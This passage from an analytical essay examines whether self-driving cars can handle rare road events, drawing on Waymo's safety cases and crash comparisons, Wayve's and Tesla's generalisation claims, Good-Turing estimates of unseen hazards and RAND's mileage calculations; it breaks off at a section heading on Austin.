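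The reply is that an operator can measure the danger of stopping and keep cars off the roads where stopping is most dangerous. Waymo took its cars off freeways twice in 2026, but both times it had already judged them ready to drive there.

Many cars can also stop at once. Cars with the same software are likely to stop for the same reason, as many of Apollo Go's did in Wuhan. Koopman warns that a power cut could leave a large number of cars needing help from the same few remote staff.

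Koopman's more basic objection is that a car may not detect when it is in a situation it can't handle. Machine-learning systems tend to be over-confident in situations they were not trained for. His team once tested an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rain or construction zones. Such a system would not stop or ask for help, because it would not detect anything unusual.

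The best answer is that some protections work even when the car's software misinterprets a scene. Lidar registers a person in a yellow coat as a solid upright object. If the camera software mistakes the coat for a road sign, a separate distance check can still keep the car from hitting the person. This is a strong answer for solid objects, but it doesn't help with wet concrete, floodwater or a police officer's raised hand, because the danger or instruction doesn't come from an obstacle. A car that relies on geometry is therefore most at risk when it wrongly classifies the road as clear.

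### Growing city by city

An operator can also reduce the number of unusual situations its cars meet by choosing where they drive. Waymo's limits are looser than the phrase "restricted operation" suggests. The operating domain in its California filing includes freeways, rural roads, all speed limits, all hours, and all rain and fog. The main limits are snow, ice and the boundary of the approved area, although Waymo can set tighter limits from day to day. Zoox operates under much narrower conditions. Before Waymo drives without a human in a new area, it studies how people drive there, updates the software and runs a validation process. It also says its technology has proved "highly transferable".

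To decide whether a system is ready, companies draw up a safety case, which the industry standard UL 4600 defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Because the environment is part of the claim, a case for Phoenix does not automatically cover Boston. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains that Waymo's case aims to show the "absence of unreasonable risk", since no driving is free of risk. The case covers equipment faults, bad driving by a system that is working normally, and hazards in running the service, including remote assistance.

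The twelve criteria in the 2025 paper supply much of the evidence. Waymo tests the software in simulated conflicts that other road users start, and compares it with a model of a sober driver who is watching the danger. It also predicts crash rates and compares them with a human benchmark. For crashes likely to cause serious injury, it tracks how often new kinds of dangerous scenario appear. This last measure is directly relevant to the long tail, because if new kinds keep appearing at the same rate, the company has not seen most of them.

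Staff responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which advises a safety board. The board can approve a release with conditions on weather, on how quickly it reaches the fleet, and on how many miles the cars may drive in each city. A cap on miles limits the harm from problems that nobody has found. To use invented numbers, new software might have a hidden flaw that causes a serious crash once every 50 million miles on average. If the board allows five million miles before the next review, the chance of such a crash in that time is about one in ten.

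All of this is more demanding than counting test miles, but outsiders can't check much of it. Favarò and colleagues publish no targets and combine the twelve results by judgement rather than a formula. Waymo (2025) acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to build such a case. The company sets its own pass mark and decides whether it has passed. The evidence from outside this process is the driving record after deployment. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million rider-only miles.

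Koopman objects that self-driving cars keep meeting new rare situations as a service expands. Each city has its own habits, and his examples include chairs that residents leave in the street to reserve parking spaces, and students who run across a busy road from the bus just before lectures. More driving in the same city also turns up new rare situations. Retraining may not fix a problem even after the company has found it. He suspects that this is especially true of end-to-end systems, where engineers can struggle to work out what data would correct a bad behavior.

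The companies can answer that most of what their cars encounter in a new city will be familiar, and that they can slow their expansion if it isn't. They also don't claim to catch every edge case. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes software that searches driving records for failures likely to recur, such as missing a half-hidden pedestrian, and deliberately ignores "black swan" combinations that will probably never happen again. Koopman agrees that companies only need to catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk, but he thinks that is easily a decade away, if they can do it at all.

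An operator that can choose its limits can reasonably aim to make engineering and restricted operation enough, but a car that has to go anywhere can't rely on such limits. Mobileye, which wants to sell self-driving well beyond a few mapped cities, is adding a slower layer of software meant to understand context. Schwiger (2026), in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, announced the layer in January 2026. It sits above the software that finds open lanes and calculates paths.

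## The case that learned models can supply the generality driving needs

Mobileye is adding some grasp of context to an engineered system, while Tesla, the London company Wayve, the chipmaker NVIDIA and many university groups would rather have a model learn most of the job from data. They accept that driving takes more generality than hand-built software has, but they treat generality as a matter of degree. A car that handles a familiar junction in unusual weather has a little. A car that can drive in a city missing from its training data has more, and one that learned to drive on the left and can cope on the right has more still. None of these cars could do a task unrelated to driving, such as medical diagnosis.

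*A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving tasks into three levels. The sensorimotor level covers detecting objects and working the controls. Egocentric reasoning covers reacting to nearby vehicles and planning a manoeuvre, such as parking. The social-cognitive level covers common sense, traffic law and other people's intentions, for example whether a driver will let the car merge. Level 4 robotaxis already carry passengers, so Yu and colleagues go too far in thinking that the social-cognitive level keeps cars from reaching Level 4. The scale is still useful for judging how much reasoning a particular set of roads requires.

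### Learning to drive from driving

In a conventional system, engineers fix the list of what perception passes on to planning. Outside a school, that might include the position of every parked car but leave out a pair of feet visible underneath one. An end-to-end model has no such list. Training adjusts the whole network according to how well it drives, so the network can learn to keep any detail of the image that helps it drive better.

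Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two stages of training. In the first, the model learns to predict what good human drivers did with the wheel and pedals. It picks up habits that nobody wrote down, such as where to position the car in a lane and how to merge politely. Copying works badly in rare situations, because the data contains few examples of them and people handle them inconsistently.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different actions and scores higher for wide safety margins, smooth driving and fewer human corrections. Much of this practice happens in simulation, where developers can stage sudden cut-ins and unusual roadworks as often as they like. NVIDIA unveiled tools for this in early 2026. Nebot and Berrio Perez think this stage could make a model safer than the people it copied, though they concede that it depends on well-chosen rewards and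 realistic simulation.

They also report that models trained on millions of hours of driving respond properly to roadworks, emergency vehicles and odd pedestrians, although nobody programmed those responses. This shows that the models learn, but it is weaker evidence that they generalise, because the training data contains a great many roadworks. Showing that they generalise would require testing them on scenes missing from the data, and outsiders can't search a company's data to identify such scenes.

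### Knowledge from text and images

Levy and Murnane's laser system lacked the information that children chase balls. A driving log might lack it too, if no child followed a ball while the cameras were running. Yu and colleagues argue that large language models have learned such facts from the internet, so a car that uses one can slow down for the ball before any child appears. Mitchell worried that people rarely write common sense down, but they apparently mention enough of it in passing for a model to learn a good deal of it.

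Yu and colleagues accept that these models work very differently from human minds, but think the models imitate deliberation well enough to help. The survey doesn't resolve the harder problem of the models' speed. A car at 72 km/h travels 20 metres for every second a model takes to deliberate, so deliberation can't replace quick reactions.

Tesla has been moving in this direction. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), Musk promised "reasoning" in version 14.3 of Full Self-Driving. His example was a car that drops its passengers at a shop entrance and then finds a parking space. That would be convenient, but it has little to do with anticipating that a child may follow a ball into the road.

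### Wayve's tests in new places

A model that has generalised should be able to drive in places it has never seen, without a detailed local map. Wayve, founded in 2017, has made this its main argument. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes an early model that learned from less than 40 hours of driving in Cambridge and could go round the block and obey traffic lights.

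Wayve took its British-trained model to the United States in late 2024, where it did worse at first. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* reports a fivefold improvement after 100 hours of American data and a fortyfold improvement after another 400 hours. By then, after only eight weeks, the model was approaching its British performance, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Training on data from several countries also worked better than training on local data alone. EVMagz reports that performance in Japan doubled in a month, with local driving making up 1 percent of the data.

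These results fit the idea that generality comes in degrees very well. The model performed worse when it changed countries, and a small amount of local training recovered most of the loss. But an improvement given as a multiple means little without the starting rate. If a car needs a correction every mile, a fortyfold improvement leaves it needing one every 40 miles.

Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) describes how a single model drove in 90 cities across Europe, North America and Asia in 90 days, without high-definition maps or retraining between cities. It drove for more than 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas, on roads that included Alpine hairpins and the backstreets of Yokohama. By the end of 2025 the total had passed 500 cities.

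Wayve calls this "zero-shot" driving, meaning that nobody tuned the model for a particular city, though the model may have had data from there. Of the first 90 cities, 62 percent were new to Wayve's own test fleet, but only 14 percent (about 13 cities) were missing from its data altogether. Wayve had sparse data from carmakers or other companies for another 47 percent. For the full year, Business Chief's *What Wayve’s $8.6B Valuation Tells Automotive Leaders* counts 219 cities with no earlier local data, fewer than half of the 500. City AM's *Wayve* therefore overstates the result when it says that Wayve drove in all 500 without first collecting local data.

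Even so, a model that had only memorised its routes couldn't have driven in 219 new cities. How well it drove is much less clear. A human supervised all 10,000 hours, and Wayve reports the number of cities and hours but not how often the human took over.

A reporter for The Verge rode in a Wayve car in London in November 2025, with a safety driver aboard, and was impressed. Other drivers seemed to accept the car, and a policeman raised a hand in thanks when it left him room to turn, though he may have been thanking the safety driver. Wayve had been driving in London since 2020, so the ride did not test how the car would handle a new city, and the reporter was not sure about trying it in one.

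Waabi, which builds self-driving trucks, reports a different kind of transfer. It says its software drove a new Volvo model well from the first mile, with no new data or tuning. This shows that the software is somewhat independent of the vehicle, but not that it can handle new kinds of road.

### Tesla with and without a supervisor

Tesla's evidence covers far more driving than Wayve's tour. Tesla owners had covered over six billion miles with the supervised software by October 2025, according to Tesla North, and Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026) reports the software's approval in the Netherlands in April 2026. Tesla has also operated cars with no employee inside, which Wayve did not do on its tour.

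Tesla was slow to remove human monitors from its robotaxis. ArenaEV's *New data reveals how often Tesla's Robotaxis hit trouble* covers the first 250,000 robotaxi miles in Austin, all driven with a monitor aboard who kept a finger on a stop switch. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla had passed a million miles by October 2025 with a person in the driver's seat. Electrek quotes Tesla's finance chief as blaming regulations for that requirement. Tesla began rides without a monitor in Austin in January 2026, but in March Electrek (2026) found only one such car operating at a time, in a small part of the service area.

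After that, Tesla expanded quickly. It opened in Dallas and Houston in April, without monitors, and in three Florida cities in July. That month its AI chief claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By August, the Austin fleet seemed to have dropped its monitors altogether (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). By mid-October, Tesla's cars were covering 558,000 miles a week without a monitor, based on figures that Tesla publishes (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

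Tesla's expansion from one city to six in about half a year is evidence that its camera-only software transfers. But 438,000 of those 558,000 weekly miles were in Austin, leaving about 120,000 for the other five cities combined. All six are in Texas and Florida, and Tesla limits where its robotaxis go. In December it was still extending the Austin area to the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park, according to Kothari.

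So the driverless record shows transfer from one bounded area to another similar one. Waymo has done that too, using lidar and detailed maps, and averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week in the spring. Expansion to more cities therefore can't show that learning has made maps unnecessary.

Outsiders have also had trouble finding out why Tesla's cars crash. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla was withholding the descriptions in its federal crash reports as confidential. Without them, nobody outside the company could tell whether a car had met something new or had misjudged an ordinary turn. Remote operators also make the crashes harder to interpret. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a critical analyst's newsletter, counts five interventions by them in the latest crash reports.

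### Objections

When a supervisor grabs the wheel in time to prevent a crash, the software's error doesn't show up in the crash rate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that supervisors catch 99 out of 100 dangerous errors and the cars crash once every million miles. The software is then making a dangerous error every 10,000 miles. We can't tell from six billion supervised miles how the software would drive alone unless Tesla also publishes how often people step in, and why.

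Tesla compares its cars under supervised software with its cars under manual control, and calls this the most direct comparison available. This is a reasonable way to test whether owners are safer using the software, although they may use it on different roads from those they drive manually. It can't show whether the software is safe without a driver, because it compares a person supervising the software with a person driving alone. According to Motorhead, only 42 percent of the supervised miles in Tesla's October report were off the highway, so most came from simpler roads. Supervisors also don't prevent every crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal.

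Supporters can reply that each correction becomes training data, and that Tesla's driverless miles avoid the problem. The second reply is stronger, but Tesla has driven far fewer driverless miles than Waymo.

A single model is also harder to check than separate modules, as Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge. If the car runs a stop sign, its engineers may not find a faulty part to repair. They have to retrain the whole network with more stop signs, then test everything again in case the change has made something else worse. Yu and colleagues report that researchers are moving towards models that explain their reasoning, but find no adequate method for verifying that such models are safe in real time. The reason a model gives may also not be the real cause of what the car did.

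The strongest objection to the city counts is that most traffic in a new city is ordinary. The kerbs, signs and junctions differ, but cars still queue and pedestrians still cross. A model can adapt to these differences and still be unable to handle a hazard such as wet concrete.

The first 90 cities could reveal little about how well Wayve's model handles strange scenes. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, 10,000 hours is 200,000 miles. If a strange scene turns up every thousand miles, the cars met about 200 of them. The safety driver would have dealt with any the model couldn't handle, so Wayve could report the same cities and hours whether the model handled 20 of those scenes or 180.

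Its supporters might answer that strange scenes consist largely of familiar parts, so a model that copes with new streets should also cope with many new events. That is plausible for a mattress in the road, but less so for a police officer waving traffic through a red light, where the familiar parts suggest the wrong action. Either way, the developers would have to test the model on strange events, which would be slow if they did it by adding another hundred cities.

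### Common ground with the other two positions

Supporters of learned models agree with Marcus, Mitchell and Cummings that rules written in advance will never cover every situation on the road. Many of them also agree that a car sometimes needs to know things about people that it can't measure. Like Waymo and Mobileye, they believe a machine can drive safely without a humanlike mind. In practice they also use restrictions. Tesla's robotaxis keep to set areas, and Wayve's tour relied on supervision. In February 2026, Wayve (2026) planned robotaxi trials for that year and software for private cars from 2027, which owners would still have to supervise.

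Models with "enough generality for driving" could support or refute the case that safe driving requires broad understanding, depending on what they need to become safe. If driving data alone is enough, Mitchell and Cummings were wrong, and well-practised habits were sufficient. If developers must also add knowledge from text and images, Mitchell was right about what was missing but wrong to doubt that more training data could supply it. Tesla's and Mobileye's plans suggest that both companies expect to need some of that knowledge, at least for cars that go nearly everywhere.

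The claim that driving is AGI-complete is wrong in the first case and probably in the second, because knowing that a child may follow a ball into the road takes far less than the ability to do everything a person can. The claim would look much stronger if a safe car needed a model as broad as the best chatbots, which can already draft a contract.

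## Whether rare events can be covered by driving more miles

The simplest way to deal with rare situations is to drive until something goes wrong, fix the software and drive on. Koopman calls this "drive/fail/fix" in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), and doubts that it can make a car safe enough. Its success depends on how many kinds of surprise the roads contain, as well as how often surprises happen. A surprise here is a situation that the car handles dangerously until somebody fixes the software.

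### Two worlds with the same hazard rate

If a car meets one surprise every 100,000 miles, there could be 100 kinds of surprise that each occur once in 10 million miles, or 100,000 kinds that each occur once in 10 billion miles. A company can't tell at first which is true, because after a million miles it will have met about ten surprises in either case, and they will probably all be different.

If surprises occur independently, the chance that a kind occurring on average once every g miles has not appeared after m miles is e^(−m/g). In the few-kinds world, this chance is e^−5, or 0.7 percent, for each kind after 50 million miles, so the company has probably missed at most one kind. If all its fixes work, the car now meets a surprise about once every 15 million miles.

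In the many-kinds world, 100 million miles of driving leaves e^−0.01, or 99 percent, of the kinds unseen. By then the company has fixed about a thousand problems, and the average distance between surprises has risen from 100,000 miles to 101,000. To cover as large a share of the kinds as in the few-kinds world, it would have to drive 50 billion miles, which would take nearly 250 years at the 3.9 million miles a week that Waymo averaged in spring 2026.

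A big fleet helps with moderately rare events. strangecosmos quotes Vincent Vanhoucke, a Waymo engineer, as saying that what a driver experiences once in a lifetime happens to Waymo every week or every month. That is about right if a lifetime of driving is 800,000 miles, because Waymo then covers almost five lifetimes a week. But each kind of surprise in the many-kinds world occurs only once in 12,500 lifetimes.

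The example is a smaller version of one that Koopman gave in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. He assumed a surprise every million miles and a test of a billion miles, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. With 100,000 kinds of surprise, the test would reveal 1 percent of them. Fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises to 1.01 million miles.

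Koopman suspects that real roads resemble the many-kinds world, with a tail so heavy that the rare kinds together account for much of the risk. He concluded in 2018 that a car must handle new situations and detect when it has encountered a surprise, because its developers can't find every surprise beforehand.

### Between the two worlds

Different kinds of surprise are probably not equally common. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common kind has a probability proportional to 1/i^β. With a smaller β, rare kinds make up a larger share of all surprises. After n surprises, a car has met most of the kinds with a probability above 1/n, and the chance that the next surprise is of a new kind shrinks roughly as n^(−(β−1)/β). Halving that chance takes about four times as many miles if β is 2, and about 32 times as many if β is 1.25.

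A learned model may need to meet a situation many times before it handles it well. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua attribute this to the common scenes. A driver can often safely do several things, but the recording shows only one, so training on ordinary driving keeps changing the model in random directions and obscures what it learns from a rare scene. In their calculation, a scene that is half as common needs four times as much training. If the frequency of the kth most common scene is proportional to k^−β, with β at 1.25, halving the error takes about a thousand times as much data.

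The paper proves this for a small artificial network and only conjectures that it is worse for the large ones in cars. The value of 1.25 wasn't measured on roads, though the paper points out that it reproduces the slow improvement seen in language models. Mobileye also sells an alternative to simply collecting more data, so it has an interest in the result. But the calculation shows why a company could encounter a rare situation several times without fixing how its cars handle it.

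### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can estimate the chance that its next surprise will be of a new kind, even if it doesn't know how many kinds exist. It divides the number of kinds it has seen exactly once by the total number of surprises it has seen. Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out this method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023).

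We can see why by treating any surprise in the log as the most recent one. It would have been new if the log contained no other surprise of its kind, so the share of one-offs is the share of surprises that would have been new had they come last.

After 50 million miles, the log contains about 500 surprises in each world. In the few-kinds world, only about three kinds appear exactly once, so the estimate is under 1 percent. In the many-kinds world, nearly all 500 surprises are one-offs, so the estimate is above 99 percent. The difference is already clear at 10 million miles, when about 37 of the 100 surprises are one-offs in the few-kinds world, compared with practically all of them in the many-kinds world.

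*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2011) describes a way to estimate how often new items will appear, counting only "interesting" items among many ordinary ones. A fleet operator could use it to estimate new surprises per mile by dividing the number of surprises seen exactly once by the miles driven.

To use this method, a company needs to log surprises by kind, including those that ended harmlessly. It also needs to keep logging a situation after fixing it. Otherwise no kind would appear twice, and the company would wrongly estimate that nearly everything was still unseen. The method also works only if the fleet keeps driving on the same mix of roads, so a figure from Phoenix would be of little use in Boston.

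It isn't clear that any company publishes such a log, and mileage and crash totals aren't enough to make the estimate. Federal crash reports could provide a partial log where companies leave the descriptions in, but they would omit near misses. Tesla was not leaving the descriptions in in February 2026. Waymo tracks how often new kinds of dangerous scenario appear, as one of its release criteria, so it may have the data to make the estimate privately.

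### Showing that the average is low

A company can show that its cars seldom kill anyone without seeing every kind of surprise. If one surprise in a thousand is fatal in the many-kinds world, the death rate is one per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, even though 99 percent of the kinds remain unseen. The average depends on how badly the car handles surprises it has never met.

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, worked out for the research organisation RAND how many miles such a demonstration takes. They started with the easiest case, in which nobody dies. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)^n. To be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher than F, a company must drive far enough that a fleet with rate F would have had only a 5 percent chance of avoiding a death:

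    (1 − F)^n = 0.05
    n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3 / F

The American traffic death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so n, the required number of miles, is about 275 million. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed 12.5 years to drive that far, and Google had 55 cars at the time. Waymo now drives that distance in about 16 months.

A newer death rate changes the required mileage only slightly. The federal road safety regulator's early estimate for 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which gives 250 million miles. Any rate between 1.0 and 1.3 gives between 230 and 300 million.

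A death raises the requirement much more, to about 435 million miles at the 2013 rate, and a second death raises it to nearly 580 million. These figures come from the Poisson distribution, which suits small counts. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises earlier calculations, including RAND's, for using the bell curve when crashes are few, and offers a method for fleets with up to ten fatal crashes.

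It takes far longer to show that a self-driving car is slightly safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a car whose true death rate was 20 percent below the human one would have to drive 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of proving the difference, and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance. For a 5 percent improvement, an 80 percent chance would take 215 billion miles. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20 percent improvement in the injury rate. Waymo's fleet has already driven more than that without a human driver.

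Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before putting cars on sale. They were right, but companies got around this by starting with small fleets and gathering most of the miles in service. The calculation still assumes that the car and the roads stay the same, while the software changes every few weeks or months and the fleet moves into new cities. The death rate for human drivers also changes, and was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

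A car can also have a good average and still fail every time in a particular situation. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing the traffic.

### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, think the main difficulty is that dangerous events are rare, and that it isn't essential whether the distribution has a long tail. In their view, these events are so rare among the many possible combinations of weather, roads and behavior that almost none of the data contains anything useful about them.

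Training adjusts a network by averaging corrections computed from many examples. If only one example in a million contains a useful correction, the rest add noise. Liu and Feng prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the variance of the average is then at least a million times what it would be if the network trained only on the useful examples. Existing methods for rebalancing training data usually handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. As a car gets safer, it also produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

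This explains well why even one known hazard is hard to learn and test. But the shape of the tail still matters to a company fixing surprises one at a time. Surprises are rare in both invented worlds, and the company runs out of them only in the few-kinds world.

Liu and Feng suggest three remedies, which a company can combine: training on more data about rare events, reducing how often dangerous situations arise, and building models that generalise and reason better. On the third, they point out that people usually learn to drive in less than a hundred hours. They say the abilities required are in line with the development of artificial general intelligence, but they don't claim that a safe car must have it.

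### Making rare events common in simulation

Simulation lets a company skip the uneventful miles. Suppose, with invented numbers, that another car cuts in dangerously once every 100,000 miles, and that the driverless car crashes in one of every thousand such cases. On the road, that produces one crash per 100 million miles. A simulator can stage 10,000 cut-ins and produce about ten crashes, as many as a billion miles of driving would. The company then corrects for how much more often cut-ins occur in the simulator than on the road.

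Liu and Feng helped develop a method of this kind, called dense deep reinforcement learning. It trains the other vehicles in the simulator to make dangerous moves and learns only from the moments that matter for safety. They say many other accelerated methods can handle only short scenes with a few moving objects.

The simulated drivers also have to behave like real ones. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared the recorded accelerations of human-driven and automated cars in the United States, Europe and China with a neural network's predictions. Many simulators assume that the differences between the two follow a bell curve, but differences of more than five standard deviations were on average about 70,000 times as common as a bell curve implies. A power law, in which extreme values become rare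 much more slowly, came close to the observed frequency.

The factor of 70,000 probably overstates how often drivers do something extreme. In the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to Waymo's data, about 3 percent of deviations lie beyond five standard deviations, which is far too many to all be emergencies. The network probably predicted too narrow a spread for ordinary driving. Still, a simulator that relies on a bell curve is likely to produce too few sudden swerves and hard stops, making the car look safer than it is.

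Even a realistic simulator "only tests things you have thought of", as Koopman noted on his slides. Simulation can therefore save billions of miles of test driving on known hazards, but it may not reveal any unknown ones. Mcity (2019), the University of Michigan's vehicle-testing centre, proposed accelerated tests for the scenarios behind the most common crashes and separate tests for unusual cases.

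### The march of nines

In an October 2025 interview that strangecosmos reprints, Karpathy described progress on self-driving as a "march of nines," in which each nine takes the same amount of work. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has the first nine, 99 percent is the second, and 99.9 percent is the third. He thought Tesla had gained perhaps two or three nines in his five years there and had more left to gain.

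Karpathy's rule would be exactly true in the few-kinds world if "work" meant miles, because every 23 million miles there cuts the unseen share to a tenth. It would be badly wrong under a heavy tail, such as a Zipf world with β at 2, where each further nine requires a hundred times as many total miles as the one before. However, Karpathy was talking about engineering effort, and better simulators and models can make up some of the difference. His rule is one engineer's recollection, without published failure rates to support it, so we can't use it to determine which kind of tail roads have.

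### Which tail real roads have

Koopman's 2018 slide on the subject is headed "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)", and in 2026 Koopman still writes only that the distribution might be too heavy for companies to catch enough rare events. Mobileye's calculation assumes a Zipf curve. Chen and colleagues measured a real tail, but it describes how sharply cars speed up, slow down or swerve, not how many kinds of surprise exist. The same sharp braking could result from a few odd motives or a great many. None of these works establishes whether roads produce few kinds of surprise or many.

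Any count of the kinds of situation a system faces depends on what qualifies as one kind. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this matters using recordings from wearable motion sensors. It extends the Good-Turing method to estimate how much of a system's work falls in kinds of situation that the system has seen fewer than some minimum number of times. Sorting 1,533 recordings by activity alone gave 14 kinds. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of the movement gave 78, and the share of work in rarely seen kinds rose. With a still finer division, about 95 percent of the probability lay in kinds with fewer than five recordings, although the wearers' behavior had not become any less predictable.

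The same would happen with a log of road surprises. A mattress in the lane could count as one kind of surprise, or as a different kind by day, at night and in rain. It makes sense for a company fixing surprises to group situations that a single fix would solve. The number of kinds then depends on the car as well as the road. A car that generalises better needs fewer separate fixes, so it effectively faces a lighter tail.

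Mobileye tries to reduce the long tail of rare failures by searching for ones that recur. For example, if a detector seems to miss people unless their head, torso and legs are visible, the software looks for more such cases, confirms the pattern and trains the detector on the whole group. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conclude that the long tail is huge but "enumerable".

Surprises that consist of ordinary things in an unusual combination may be harder to cover by driving more miles. Koopman asks what a car would do about a student with a stop sign printed on a T-shirt. A hundred ordinary features can be combined in threes in 161,700 ways. Most of those combinations are harmless, but nobody can tell from a list which ones are not. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua name several of the groups they have found, including aeroplanes on the road, but they don't say how many there are or how fast new ones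 are still appearing.

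## What the crash record of driverless fleets shows

Nearly all the evidence on driverless crash rates concerns Waymo. To calculate a crash rate, researchers need to know both how many crashes the cars had and how far they drove. Waymo publishes the distance for its driverless cars, but its American competitors mostly don't.

### Building a human benchmark

Crash counts for driverless cars and for people come from very different records. Until 2025, American operators of driverless cars had to report almost any contact to the federal road safety regulator, even a car scraping its underside entering a car park. By contrast, about half of human drivers' crashes and a third of their injury crashes go unreported, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by car insurers.

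*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 56.7 million rider-only miles driven through January 2025. Kusano works for Waymo. The team took Waymo's crashes from federal reports and human drivers' crashes from state police records. It concentrated on crashes that are hard to overlook: those with a reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a suspected serious injury or death. For the human benchmark, it included only similar vehicles on the kinds of road Waymo used, in the same places.

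Waymo's researchers describe three further adjustments. They count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, each has had one crash in 100 miles, although counting crashes in police records would give one crash in 200 miles. They also raise the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 percent of injury crashes that go unreported. Finally, they give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since crashes are more frequent in dense districts.

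Kusano and colleagues sorted the crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo had 96 percent fewer injury crashes than the benchmark (confidence interval 87 to 99 percent). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly rarer, as were single-vehicle crashes and secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision. Waymo was not significantly worse in any type, though some types had few crashes to compare.

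### Waymo's figures through June 2026

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271 million miles, and reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have, a reduction of 82.12 percent. These figures imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,024. The same calculation for crashes with a serious injury or death gives about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers.

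Waymo also gives counts of injury crashes for the main types:

| Crash type | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
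| Secondary | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Fewer crashes at junctions account for nearly half of the total reduction in crashes. Nearly half of the injury crashes Waymo still has are front-to-rear collisions, and a car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers ranges from 65 percent in Los Angeles to 90 percent in San Francisco. Most of that spread comes from differences in the human crash rate. Waymo's own rate is between 0.5 and 0.9 injury crashes per million miles in all five cities, while the human benchmark is 2.5 in Los Angeles and 6.7 in San Francisco.

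### The insurance institute's study

In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the institute, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human crash figures as the police recorded them and removed trivial crashes from the driverless figures.

The researchers started with 977 incidents that companies reported between July 2021 and December 2024. They dropped those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that weren't really crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. That left 736 with a usable description. For each one, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. They answered yes or maybe for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars with no driver.

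Waymo's cars had driven about 50 million miles without a driver and had 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding freeways, had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. The human average is weighted towards Los Angeles, where people drive a lot and Waymo had driven little, but weighting it by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a 67 percent reduction.

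Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's vehicles had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, against 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent. Waymo's own estimate of the reduction is almost the same, although its method is very different. Its rates are higher, at 0.67 for its vehicles and 3.77 for people, because it includes minor injuries in its own count and adds unreported ones to the human count.

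In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars ran into the car in front only twice, a rate 91 percent below that of human drivers. Other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 13 times, a rate 40 percent lower than for human-driven cars, though the difference just misses statistical significance. There is therefore no sign that cautious braking causes more people to hit Waymo's cars from behind. Only collisions with cyclists had a higher rate than for human drivers, but there were just three of these, and Waymo's later, much larger dataset clearly shows a lower rate.

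### Why Austin looked different

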